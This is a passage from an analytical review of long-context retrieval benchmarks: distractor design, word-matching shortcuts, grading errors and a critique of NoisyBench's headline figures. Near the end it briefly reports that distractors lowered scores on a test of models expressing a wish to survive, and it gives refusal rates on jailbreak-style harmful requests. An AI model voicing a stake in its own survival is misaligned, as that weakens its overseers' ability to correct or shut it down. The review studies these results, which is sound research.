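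To isolate the effect of distractors, the researchers always gave the model every conversation that contained evidence, added up to 40 others and shuffled them all together. The added conversations were either "strong" distractors, which the researchers describe as in-domain, or "weak" ones from the other four domains. The answer the model gave from the evidence alone received a fixed score of 10, and two LLM judges scored its other answers by how well they preserved that answer. The scores below use the paper's rescaled range of 0 to 100. The losses are calculated from the published results for 10 added conversations.

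| Model | Loss with 10 strong distractors | Loss with 10 weak distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 51.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 36.9 | 28.7 |

The strong distractors in this comparison are not really from the question's own domain, so it does not test same-domain distractors against distractors from elsewhere. Qing and colleagues had a language model read each evidence conversation and write new ones that shared 5 to 10 of its keywords but were obviously about something else. One question asks how a runner's body responded as the long runs increased. Its distractor describes a "2:30 run" that is a field test of a robotic vehicle, and it mentions voltage sags instead of tired legs. Another question is about freezing up in therapy, and its distractor is about a rescue dog that freezes at the vet's.

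The experiment compares two kinds of text from other domains, one that borrows the evidence's vocabulary and one that doesn't. Scores fell 8 to 19 points further with the borrowed vocabulary, even though any careful reader would see that those distractors are plainly wrong. This suggests that mixing domains can make a test considerably harder if the builder chooses documents whose wording overlaps with the evidence.

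Qing and colleagues also conclude that distractor difficulty matters more than context length, but their figures don't support this. Weak distractors lowered scores by 64% to 78% as much as strong ones did. With 40 added conversations, scores with weak distractors fell to between 57 and 60, and Qwen3-Max scored 57.2 with strong ones, so the choice of distractor made almost no difference to that model.

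Distractors may not cause all of the loss. The researchers got the starting score of 100 by scoring a lightly reworded copy of the reference answer. In a real run, the model writes a new answer, which may organise a financial plan differently and lose marks even if the model ignored every distractor. This inflates the loss in both columns but shouldn't affect the gap between them.

Differences in length could affect the gap. The instructions for strong distractors specify the same length as the evidence conversation, but weak ones have the usual length for their own domain. Conversations about company filings are roughly 9,000 tokens long, several times the length of the others. For questions in the other four domains, the weak distractors were therefore probably longer on average than the strong ones, which would make the harm from borrowed words look smaller than it is. For questions about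 company filings, the harm would look larger than it is.

Qing and colleagues describe two examples of cross-domain confusion in Mem0, a system that compresses past conversations into short notes and retrieves some of them for each question. When asked to summarise a student's AI assignments, which included work on kidney disease data, Mem0 retrieved notes on a short story about a biochemist with kidney disease, and the model described the story as the student's work. When asked to plan a family's cash flow, it retrieved advice on holding cash in a board game, and the model declined to make a plan because the notes were about a game. Both are failures of evidence access, since the model did not receive the notes on the real assignments and finances. Compression may have contributed, because a one-line note about "emergency liquidity" has lost most of the context that shows it is about a game.

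### A test without any mixing

By contrast, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made each corpus in *AuthTrace* as uniform as possible. They collected 860 works by five modern Chinese prose writers and kept each writer's works in a separate corpus. A writer returns to the same subjects in the same style and vocabulary, so most of the corpus is a plausible distractor. Each of the 2,099 questions needs evidence from one work, from two, or from three or more.

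One of the tested systems splits the works into 300-character chunks and retrieves ten with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the embedding model that did best in EverMemBench-S. It found 91.0% of the gold evidence for questions that needed one work, 54.9% for those that needed two and 31.9% for those that needed three or more. In EverMemBench-S, the same model found all the gold documents for 79% of the multi-document questions with eight domains mixed. The contrast fits the idea that a narrow corpus is harder to search than a broad one, but it is only suggestive because the two benchmarks differ in language, passage length and scoring.

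Wu and colleagues also found that missing evidence lowered answer scores more than extra distractors did. When they raised the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 15, the share of useful passages fell from 20.8% to 9.9%, but the share of gold evidence found rose from 67.2% to 76.7%, and answer scores rose from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100. Across systems and question types, answer scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of evidence found. Some of that correlation must come from the questions, because those that need several works are harder both to find evidence for and to answer.

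The study's long-context result is less informative because the model, which read each author's works directly, saw at most the first 150,000 characters of each corpus, about 37% of the text. It scored 27.9, far below the retrieval systems. Given the exact gold quotations, the model scored 81.6 on questions that need one work. If those questions are spread evenly over the text, a model that scored 81.6 when the right work was present and zero otherwise would average about 30. The long-context model scored 28.0 on those questions, so most of the shortfall probably comes from missing works rather than confusion between similar ones.

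AuthTrace could provide a controlled test of mixing. The researchers could keep each input the same length and fill it with works by either one author or all five, always including the gold works. The language, period and broad type of writing would stay the same, and only the author would vary. The main experiments keep the authors separate, so they don't show how much harder a single-author corpus is than a mixed one.

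### When mixing makes a test harder

At a fixed length, adding text from other fields usually means removing text from the question's own field. A 512,000-token input of payroll records may contain hundreds that resemble Alex's. If the builder replaces seven eighths of the input with medical, legal and engineering documents, most of those similar records disappear. The mixed test will probably be easier, even though it looks more varied, because the number of hard negatives matters much more than their share of the input.

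Adding text from other fields while keeping all the payroll records can only make the test harder, but perhaps not by much. In EverMemBench-S, such an addition hardly affected the embedding models. Luo and colleagues found that documents on other topics lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy much less than hard negatives did. A language model that has to combine facts from several places may lose more accuracy, as the results with weak distractors in UTILMEM suggest, but that loss would probably occur with any long text.

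Documents from other fields make a test harder when they share something with the evidence besides its subject, such as keywords, as the board-game advice did, or layout. Annual reports from a bank, an airline and a hospital group are a better mixture than a report, a poem and a software manual, because a model can't rule out two of the three by their format. Such documents also need collision testing against every question.

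Some questions need evidence from two domains. For example, finding out whether an illness caused Alex's lower pay in one year takes both a payroll record and a medical letter, so mixing domains is part of the task and not just a way to add distractors. For these questions, the builder should include hard negatives from both domains. If only the payroll record has them, the medical letter will be as easy to find as a needle in unrelated text, and the question won't test whether the model can tell the right letter from similar ones.

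Published results for any mixed test should also give the number of passages from the question's own field. A second run at the same length, with documents from other fields replaced by more documents from the question's field, would show whether mixing fields made the test harder or easier.

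## Telling reasoning from word matching

A program could choose Alex's 2023 pay records over the 2022 total without reasoning, by discarding every sentence that doesn't contain "2023". A hard negative that differs from the evidence in one visible word may therefore test only careful word matching. One way to rule this out is to write questions that share no distinctive words with the evidence.

### Questions without shared words

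*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) is a needle test built on this principle. One of its needles reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" A model can connect the two only if it knows that Kiasma is in Helsinki. Some questions take two steps. If Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and the question asks who has been to Saxony, the model has to connect the opera house to Dresden and Dresden to Saxony. Others rely on everyday knowledge, such as that a vegan can't eat fish.

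The researchers measured the overlap as the share of each question's words that also occur in the relevant text. The average was 0.905 for the original needle test, 0.553 for BABILong and 0.069 for NoLiMa.

The researchers built the haystacks from short snippets of ten books, which they first cleaned. An embedding model listed the 20 words in the books most similar to each question's keyword, and a researcher deleted sentences containing words that were too similar. Llama 3.3 70B then read the books in chunks of 1,000 characters and flagged anything that might answer a question, and a researcher reviewed the flagged text. When needles were planted in chunks of that size, the model answered 99.8% of the questions correctly, so it had the knowledge needed for this check.

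The test has 58 pairs of a question and a needle. With five haystacks and 26 needle positions, that makes 7,540 trials at each length. For each pair, the researchers took the highest of its average scores at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, then averaged these across all pairs to get a base score. The base score shows whether a model can make the connection when there is little text to search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 13 models.

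| Model | Base score | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 75.4 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8 | 67.7 | 44.2 | 20.6 | 13.7 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their base score, although all of them accepted at least 128,000 tokens. The base score is the best of three lengths, so chance variation inflates it slightly, but not enough to explain losses this large. Prompting models to reason step by step helped, as did using reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, but scores still declined beyond 16,000 tokens in both cases.

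The researchers also tested the effect of shared words directly. Models reached high accuracy when the question and the needle had words in common, but accuracy fell severely when the question's words appeared in distractors instead. A made-up distractor of this kind would be "The newspaper ran a long article about Helsinki", which names the city but not anyone who has been there. The first cleaning pass removed such sentences from the main test, so its scores show the effect of length without help from shared words, not the effect of hard negatives.

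### Scores for newer models

According to a note in the paper, later models such as GPT-4.1 do better but still start to decline at lengths far below their limits. Few 2026 models have public NoLiMa scores. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists only MiniCPM-SALA on its *NoLiMa 32K* page, with 54.5% at 32,000 tokens. Its *NoLiMa 64K* page gives the same model 42.9% at twice that length. The frontier models of late 2026 may do far better, given GPT-6 Astra's results on MRCR.

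Small open models still do poorly. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, while Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method, which adjusts the model's position encoding according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. The adjustment doesn't give the model new knowledge, such as where Kiasma is, so many of the original errors must have come from failing to find the needle.

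### Grading needles by similarity

Chroma objects that 42 of NoLiMa's 58 pairs (72.4%) need outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge and matching without shared words at the same time. Base scores on short inputs partly resolve this problem. GPT-4o's base score was 99.3%, so it knew nearly all the facts, and its losses on longer inputs must have another cause. The objection is stronger for models like Llama 3.1 8B, whose base score was only 76.7%.

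Chroma also objects to dividing questions into those that share words with the needle and those that don't, since real questions fall anywhere in between. For its own test, it wrote eight needles for each theme's question. All of them gave the answer in plain terms, but they varied in how closely they matched the question, measured by cosine similarity. Before writing the needles, the team retrieved the ten haystack passages closest to each question and checked by hand that none answered it.

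Models did well on short inputs even with the needles least similar to the question, so the difficulty of matching question to needle can't by itself explain why accuracy on those needles fell faster as the input grew. The needle's position made no notable difference.

However, cosine similarity doesn't separate shared words from shared meaning. A sentence that repeats the question's words usually gets a high similarity too, so the less similar needles may have been harder because they shared fewer words with the question, because they were vaguer, or both. Builders who grade needles by similarity should also report how many words each needle shares with the question.

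### Filler that looks like the evidence

A model can also find a needle because it looks out of place. In a haystack of book snippets, a remark about Yuki and a museum may stand out even if the model doesn't connect the museum with Helsinki. *Logic Haystacks* (2026) avoids this by using filler of the same kind as the evidence. The text consists of logical statements in simplified English, and the model has to find the ones that produce a contradiction. Because a program generates each statement along with its formal logic, it can prove that the filler doesn't interfere with the evidence, so collision testing is unnecessary.

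The texts run to 2,048 clauses (about 25,000 tokens), but models' ability to find the evidence broke down at only 128 clauses (about 1,600 tokens). No clause can be recognized as evidence by itself, because it matters only for what it implies in combination with others. Finding the evidence therefore takes reasoning. The distinction between finding evidence and using it is clear enough in a needle test, but it mostly disappears here.

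MLRBench, from *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026), has a similar aim. It is based on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises with statements such as "Mary went to the kitchen", and scatters the statements through filler that resembles them. It covers seven languages and lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The main results come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Prompted to reason step by step, it answered only 59.8% of the questions correctly even with no filler, and 25.3% at 128,000 tokens.

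How closely the filler resembles the evidence explains little of this loss. Hengle and colleagues compared three kinds of filler at lengths from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy averaged 72% with synthetic statements similar to the evidence, 74% with natural text and 75% with random noise. Most of the loss occurred at much greater lengths, which the comparison did not cover.

They conclude that models retrieve well and reason badly, and that retrieval tests overstate what models can do. Whether reasoning declined faster depends on the measure. In English, accuracy fell from 76% at 16,000 tokens to 42% at 128,000 on basic factual questions, and from 30% to 8% on questions that chain facts. The drop was larger in percentage points for the factual questions (34 against 22), but larger as a share of the initial score for the chained ones (73% against 45%). The retrieval category also includes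 yes/no questions, on which the model scored 56% at 128,000 tokens, close to chance if the answers were balanced.

Another result raises doubts about how much the answers depended on the evidence. A retriever passed the model only the 100 sentences it ranked highest, which included 92.6% of the relevant sentences in contexts of 4,000 tokens and 43.5% in contexts of 128,000. Between those lengths, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell only from 46.2% to 41.4%. Either many of the sentences labelled relevant weren't needed to answer the questions, or the model got many answers right without all the evidence they required.

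### Answering by search

An agent can also answer long-context questions without reading the whole input. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored each long input as text files and gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a command line. The models searched the files for words with standard tools such as grep and read short passages around the matches before answering. In the results below, the model's context never exceeded 16,000 tokens, or 48,000 on the needle test. Scores are percentages.

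| Benchmark | Claude, full input | Claude, search | GPT, full input | GPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

RULER is a set of 13 synthetic tasks, mostly needle searches, and LOONG asks questions across several reports, legal cases or research papers.

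The gains on the first three benchmarks are probably exaggerated. Claude Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000 tokens, but the needle inputs were about 500,000 tokens long, the RULER inputs were 256,000 or 500,000, and the BABILong inputs were as long as a million. If BABILong's five lengths double from 64,000, its 550 questions contain about 218 million tokens of input. The full-input runs used only 72 million for Claude and 69 million for GPT, so much of the text can't have reached either model. The AA-LCR inputs, at about 100,000 tokens, did fit. On that benchmark, searching raised GPT's score by 1 point and Claude's by 19. But Claude also wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when it searched and fewer than 500 when it didn't, so some of its gain may come from reasoning more before answering.

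BABILong's facts use fixed wording, so an agent trying to locate Mary can search for "Mary" and get a short list of her movements. With such lists, both models answered more than 90% of the questions, so they could do the reasoning the benchmark requires. Belcak and colleagues attribute the perfect needle scores to the needles sharing words or well-known synonyms with the questions.

Their benchmarks don't include NoLiMa, but an agent could still attempt it by searching for landmarks in Helsinki. The model would then connect the city to its landmarks while choosing search terms, rather than while reading.

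### Five checks on one question

A test builder can find out how much of a score comes from shortcuts by running the same items under altered conditions. Suppose a test asks, "Which ferry can take 60 people, one of them in a wheelchair, on 14 May?" The input holds thousands of harbour notices and these four invented records:

| Record | Condition it misses |
|---|---|
| The Heron seats 80, has level boarding and returned to service on 10 May. | None (gold evidence) |
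| The Gull seats 75, has level boarding and returns to service on 20 May. | Date |
| The Tern seats 45, has level boarding and returned to service on 2 May. | Size |
| The Plover seats 90, has stepped boarding and returned to service on 6 May. | Wheelchair access |

As a baseline, the builder ranks every passage in the input with BM25 and counts how often the gold passage comes first. Each ferry record is 14 words long and shares only "on" and "May" with the question, so all four get the same score, and BM25 would rank the Heron's first among them a quarter of the time. If BM25 does much better than that over the whole test, a model could pass by matching words. If it does no better, keyword ranking alone isn't enough, though a model might still use some other shortcut.

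The builder should also check where BM25 ranks the records among all the passages. If the four records always rank in the top ten, BM25 can filter out nearly all of the haystack, and the length of the input adds little difficulty. BM25 came much closer to doing so in EverMemBench-S's smallest corpora than in its full collection.

The builder writes two paraphrases of the same question. One is worded more like the records, such as "Which ferry with level boarding and at least 60 seats is in service on 14 May?", and the other less like them, such as "A party of sixty, including a wheelchair user, plans to sail on the fourteenth of May. Which vessel suits them?" The answer is the same, so a model that answers from the meaning of the records should do equally well on both.

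The builder should first run both versions with only the four records. If the model fails the more distant wording in this short input, it may not connect wheelchairs with level boarding, or the question may be unclear. If it passes both versions in the short input but only the closer one in the long input, it needs shared words to find the record in a long text, which is the pattern in NoLiMa. If it passes both versions in both inputs, its success doesn't depend on those particular words.

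The builder also asks the question without any context and tells the model to guess, because a refusal would hide whether it could answer correctly. If the records describe invented ferries, the model should score no better than chance. If they describe real ones, it might have learned from its training data which ferry has level boarding. A score well above chance means that the test partly measures recall from training, or that the question or its answer options give the answer away. A score at chance shows that the model needs the input, but doesn't show which part it needs.

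To test the model without the evidence, the builder replaces the Heron record with an unrelated notice of the same length, leaves the other records in place, and tells the model that there may be no suitable ferry. The correct reply is now that no ferry fits. If the model still names the Heron, the builder has missed a false negative. If it names the Tern, it is choosing the closest match without checking every condition. It may be doing the same when it correctly names the Heron on the full input, since the Heron is the closest match there.

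For yes/no questions, the same check measures bias. In *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, Sainath runs a control prompt that keeps the format and length but removes the content of the evidence, then subtracts the control result from the original one. If a model answers yes to "Can the Heron take them?" 70% of the time without the Heron record and 85% of the time with it, the evidence accounts for only 15 points, and the rest of the apparent accuracy comes from a bias toward yes. Sainath uses such probes to separate failures to use the premises, failures to combine them and a biased final choice. Running this check on MLRBench would show whether its model answered without the missing sentences.

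**Distractors that meet every condition but one.** The Gull, the Tern and the Plover each fail one condition, so a wrong answer shows which condition the model skipped, as with Chroma's four sentences about writing advice. A model that answers "the Plover" has ignored wheelchair access. A question with three conditions needs at least three such distractors, because without the Plover, a model that never considered wheelchair access would still choose the Heron.

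But this design creates its own shortcut. Three of the four ferries have level boarding, three have enough seats and three are back in service by 14 May. Only the Heron is in the majority on all three conditions, so a program could pick it out without seeing the question. Writing eight records, one for each combination of conditions met and missed, removes this shortcut because each condition is then true of exactly four ferries. The table shows how often a model would name the Heron if it checked only some of the conditions and guessed among the remaining ferries.

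| Conditions checked | No other ferries | Three near misses | All eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| One | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| Two | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the Heron is the only ferry in the input, a model can get a perfect score without checking anything. In the other two designs, a model could score 50% either by reasoning correctly on half the questions or by always ignoring the wheelchair.

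### What a fall or a high score can mean

Suppose a model answers "the Heron" when it sees only the four records, but "the Tern" when they are scattered through 100,000 tokens of notices. It can evidently compare seats, boarding and dates, so the fall in its score doesn't show that it can't reason. It may never have found the Heron record, which would be a failure of access. Asking for the supporting passage, as *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* does with NoLiMa's needles, would help to check this. The fall could also come from an error in the test. If the builder overlooked a notice reporting that the Heron's engine failed on 12 May, the correct answer is "none", but the test marks it wrong.

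It is therefore worth doing the short run with all four records before blaming reasoning or search. If the model already chooses the Tern in that run, the problem is its reasoning or its knowledge of ferries, and a longer input can only add to it. MLRBench's 59.8% without filler is a result of this kind, so its score at 128,000 tokens can't show how much the added length hurt reasoning.

A high score is also ambiguous. A model that passes all five checks hasn't relied on BM25-style matching, one fixed wording, memory, a habitual answer or a single condition, but it may have learned a routine for records in this format. MRCR carries the same risk.

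Changing a fact in the input gives more direct evidence. The builder can swap the Heron's and the Gull's dates, so that the Gull is back on 10 May and the Heron on 20 May, and change nothing else. The right answer is now the Gull. The builder then does the same with the seats and the boarding. A model that follows each swap is using all three facts, wherever it learned to do so. A model that keeps answering "the Heron" after a swap isn't using the swapped fact, even if it got the original question right.

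## Scoring the answers and reading the headline number

Every comparison in a distractor test depends on accurate marking, because the effects worth finding are often small and marking errors can easily be as large. In MUDDLE, hard negatives lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 4.1 points more than random documents did, and the first ten or so hard passages lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 4 points.

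### Marking errors

The simplest way to mark answers is string matching, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao and colleagues tried this on 200 HotpotQA questions, and it marked 36 correct answers (18% of the 200) as wrong. Typical mismatches were "3" against "three" and "Bill Clinton" against "William Jefferson Clinton". String matching also accepts wrong answers. If the reference is "3", it accepts "1930", and on the ferry question it would accept "the Tern, because the Heron is too small".

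The researchers therefore switched to an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question, the gold passage, the reference answer and the model's answer. They checked 100 of its marks by hand on each of four question sets and found that it had marked 17 correct answers wrong (4.25% of the 400). They don't report how many wrong answers it marked correct. Those errors matter in a distractor test because an answer taken from a hard negative looks like the right one, so a lenient judge may accept the mistakes the test is meant to count.

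If the marker makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, the measured effect shrinks. If it fails a share f of the correct answers and passes a share g of the wrong ones, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − f − g). With f at 20% and g at zero, a true drop of 4 points is measured as 3.2 points.

If the judge's error rate differs between conditions, the scores can differ even when the model does equally well. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time with both random documents and hard negatives, but the judge marks 5% of its correct answers as wrong with random documents and 9% with hard negatives. The score is then 3.4 points lower with hard negatives. The judge could make more errors there if hard negatives lead the model to hedge or to copy a different form of a name.

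Using the same questions in every condition can nearly halve the margin of error on the difference between two scores. Suppose a model scores 85% on 400 questions with random documents and 81% with hard negatives. With different questions in each condition, the margin would be about 5 points. With the same questions, the tester can count the questions whose mark changed. If 24 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the difference is (24 − 8)/400, or 4 points, and its margin is about 1.96 × √(24 + 8)/400, or 2.8 points.

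Marking errors can erase most of that gain. At 4.25%, the judge would fail about 17 correct answers in each run of 400. If these fell on different questions each time, marking errors alone would change another 34 marks, and the margin would grow to 4 points. With string matching, which would fail 72 correct answers per run, the margin would be about 6 points. In practice many errors repeat, since a model that writes "3" for "three" will probably do so in both conditions. Repeated errors cancel out only when both conditions use the same questions.

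It also helps to have a person reread the answers whose marks changed. This catches marking errors that created a difference, but not errors that hid one.

### Marking the evidence as well as the answer

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* scores whether the model found the evidence as well as whether it answered correctly. It numbers the lines of the input and asks the model to list the ones that support its answer. In one example, based on NoLiMa, line 1,284 mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. Asked who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod, the model should reply "Stuart" and cite line 1,284.

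The researchers scored the answer, the evidence and the two together on 50 questions from MultiHop-RAG, each of which needs two to four facts from different news articles. The input held all the gold articles and 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. From the published scores we can work out the percentage of replies that got both right, only the answer, only the evidence, or neither.

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
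|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all evidence cited | 28 | 8 | 28 |
| Right answer, evidence incomplete | 58 | 74 | 50 |
| Wrong answer, all evidence cited | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong answer, evidence incomplete | 6 | 16 | 10 |

A model that cites all the evidence but answers wrongly has failed to use the evidence, and the other wrong answers probably come from failing to access it. At least half of each model's replies gave the right answer without citing all the evidence, and a test that scores only answers would give these replies full credit. Some may be guesses, since questions that compare two articles often have a yes-or-no answer. In others, the model may have used all the evidence but cited only some of it.

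The "bottleneck" in the paper's title refers to the retriever, not the language model. When an embedding model searched all 609 articles, its top ten passages included at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions but all the gold facts for only 19%. The three models answered 44% to 60% of the 50 questions correctly from those ten passages, compared with 78% to 86% from the long input. The researchers note that the comparison is not matched, because the retriever had to search the whole collection, while the long input always contained the gold articles. When they gave the models 200 passages, which included all the evidence for 90% of the questions, the gap shrank to between 8 and 12 points.

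Retrieval was also hard on the NoLiMa-based inputs. In one haystack of a million characters, the embedding model had to return 104 of the 5,671 passages to include the evidence for every one-step question, and 920 for every two-step question. BM25 needed 1,061 for the two-step questions, and a reranker brought the number down to 149.

The strict MultiHop-RAG evidence score requires a model to cite every gold line but doesn't penalise extra lines, so a model that cited the whole input would get full marks. Also scoring the share of cited lines that are gold would fix this.

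With four retrieved passages, all the evidence was present for only 14% of the questions, yet GPT-5 got full evidence marks on 38%. The scoring must have ignored gold facts that the retriever missed, which makes a poor retriever look good. A builder comparing a retrieval system with a long-context model should mark both against the full set of gold evidence.

False negatives are a problem here too. The researchers also tested questions about scientific papers, where the gold labels covered body paragraphs but not abstracts. In an early version, about 44% of the citations in one retrieval condition pointed to titles or abstracts, often because the abstract stated the answer. The researchers then told models not to cite titles or abstracts.

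A missing citation doesn't always mean that the model missed the line. In one version of the NoLiMa-based test, a second needle explains that brandade contains fish. GPT-4o cited the first needle, about a vegan, 71% of the time and the second 21% of the time. It may have already known what brandade is. To check, the researchers replaced the second needle with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, so that the model had to rely on the text. Average accuracy across models fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the share of replies with both the answer and the evidence right fell from 49.9% to 44.0%.

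Asking for citations can also change the answers. On the MultiHop-RAG questions, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but in a larger sample of 200 it lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from 75% to 54%. The prompt therefore has to be the same in every condition.

Refusals deserve a separate score. On the 50 questions about scientific papers, GPT-5 scored 0.55 when it read three retrieved paragraphs, arranged by paper, and 0.48 when it read all 11 papers in full. On the 38 questions that had an answer in the papers, it scored 0.55 with retrieval and 0.61 with the full papers. Retrieval scored higher overall because missing evidence led the model to refuse more often, which is the right response to the 12 questions with no answer.

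### NoisyBench and its headline

*Lost in the Noise*, a January 2026 paper on reasoning models, reports that distractors lower performance by "up to 80%". Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 2,766 problems from 11 existing datasets. Three datasets require answers from retrieved documents, three test reasoning (logic puzzles, competition mathematics and graduate-level science), and three test alignment, including BBQ, a test of social bias. The other two come from TauBench, in which an agent uses tools to serve shop or airline customers.

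Seven models attempted each problem under four conditions: no distractors, random documents, unrelated chat conversations and hard negatives. The hard negatives for the document questions came with the original datasets. For the reasoning and alignment problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote long documents on each problem's topic. The researchers then had a model check that each document kept the question consistent and did not give away the answer. This check removed 2.7% of the samples.

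That is a much smaller share than the 45% of questions that collision testing removed from EverMemBench-S. The generated documents may have been cleaner than real ones, or the check may have been weak. The check's prompts describe the distractor as a wrong answer option, and one requires it to be the same type of thing as the right answer, such as a date. The prompts fit the actual distractors badly, because those were documents, most of them over 12,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models under test, also marked the answers that an automatic checker had rejected.

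The table shows the ordinary average of each model's 11 scores and compares its fall with the fall in the paper's harmonic mean.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Fall with hard negatives, ordinary average | Same fall, harmonic mean (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 28.9% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 26.1% | 35.4% |
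| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 24.7% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 20.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 80.6% |

Hard negatives did the most harm to every model, and the losses are large under either averaging method. But the 80% figure comes from the weakest model, a small one with 8 billion parameters, and depends on which averaging method is used.

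The harmonic mean of 11 scores is 11 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a single score close to zero can dominate it. The small model's score on TauBench's shop tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which raised its reciprocal from 0.098 to 1.25, or 72% of the new sum. The harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The change in that one score alone would have cut it by 77%. Without the shop tasks, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 51%, from 41.5 to 20.3. The ordinary average fell by 45%, or 21.7 points.

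TauBench's retail set has 115 tasks, so a score of 0.8% means about one task solved. One more success would have raised the harmonic mean to about 10 and made the headline drop 69% instead of 81%.

Scoring within individual datasets also exaggerates some changes. An agent gets credit for a TauBench task only if it succeeds on all k attempts. If every task were equally hard and k were 4, a drop in the success rate per attempt from 57% to 30% would lower the score from 10.2 to 0.8.

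For the other datasets, the researchers mostly gave credit if any of k attempts was right, with k set to 8 unless the original benchmark had its own value. With eight attempts, random guessing would score 90% on a test with four answer options. All seven models score below that on GPQA, a four-option science test, even without distractors, so either k was smaller there or the models kept repeating the same wrong answers. The headline average combines scores from a strict rule and a lenient one.

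### The claim about random text

The paper also claims that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, citing BBQ scores that fall from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. But the lower scores come from the hard-negative condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0.

Other results partly support the claim. On a test of whether models express a wish to survive, random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5 and random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84.4 to 53.7, but DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 100 with random documents. Random text evidently doesn't always change models' behaviour for the worse, though. In a separate experiment with harmful requests written to get around safety training, random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38.1%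 to 49.0% and lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%.

The low BBQ scores with hard negatives may not show misalignment either. The right answer to many BBQ questions is that the text doesn't say who did something. A generated document about a similar situation might seem to supply the missing information, and a model that relied on it would be misreading rather than showing prejudice.

### Agents and longer reasoning

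To see how distractors affect agents, the researchers gave the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator. Without distractors, the agents did better than the plain models, but they did worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers think that agents rely too heavily on tool results, carry early mistakes into later steps and call the wrong tools after reading misleading text. This is plausible and fits the errors that the models tested in HaystackCraft made when they rewrote their own queries, but the experiment doesn't test these explanations separately.

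They also looked at whether longer reasoning helps. For each question they generated five answers, sorted them by length and compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset. Models also reasoned for longer when the distractors were more similar to the question, but not when the distractors were merely longer.

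This does not show that longer reasoning causes errors. Comparing answers to the same question rules out harder questions as the reason some answers are longer, but a model may also write more because it is already confused. Setting the amount of reasoning in advance would be a better test. In the evidence-citing study, asking models to explain their reasoning in up to three sentences raised accuracy on two-step questions by 12.3 points on average, so some reasoning helps.

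The distractors differed in length between conditions, and the random chats were the longest. The researchers partly addressed this by mixing types of distractor at a fixed total length in one experiment. Mixtures lowered scores more than any single type did, and mixtures with hard negatives lowered them most. Length can't explain those differences, but the main results don't control for it.

### Training models to use the right passage

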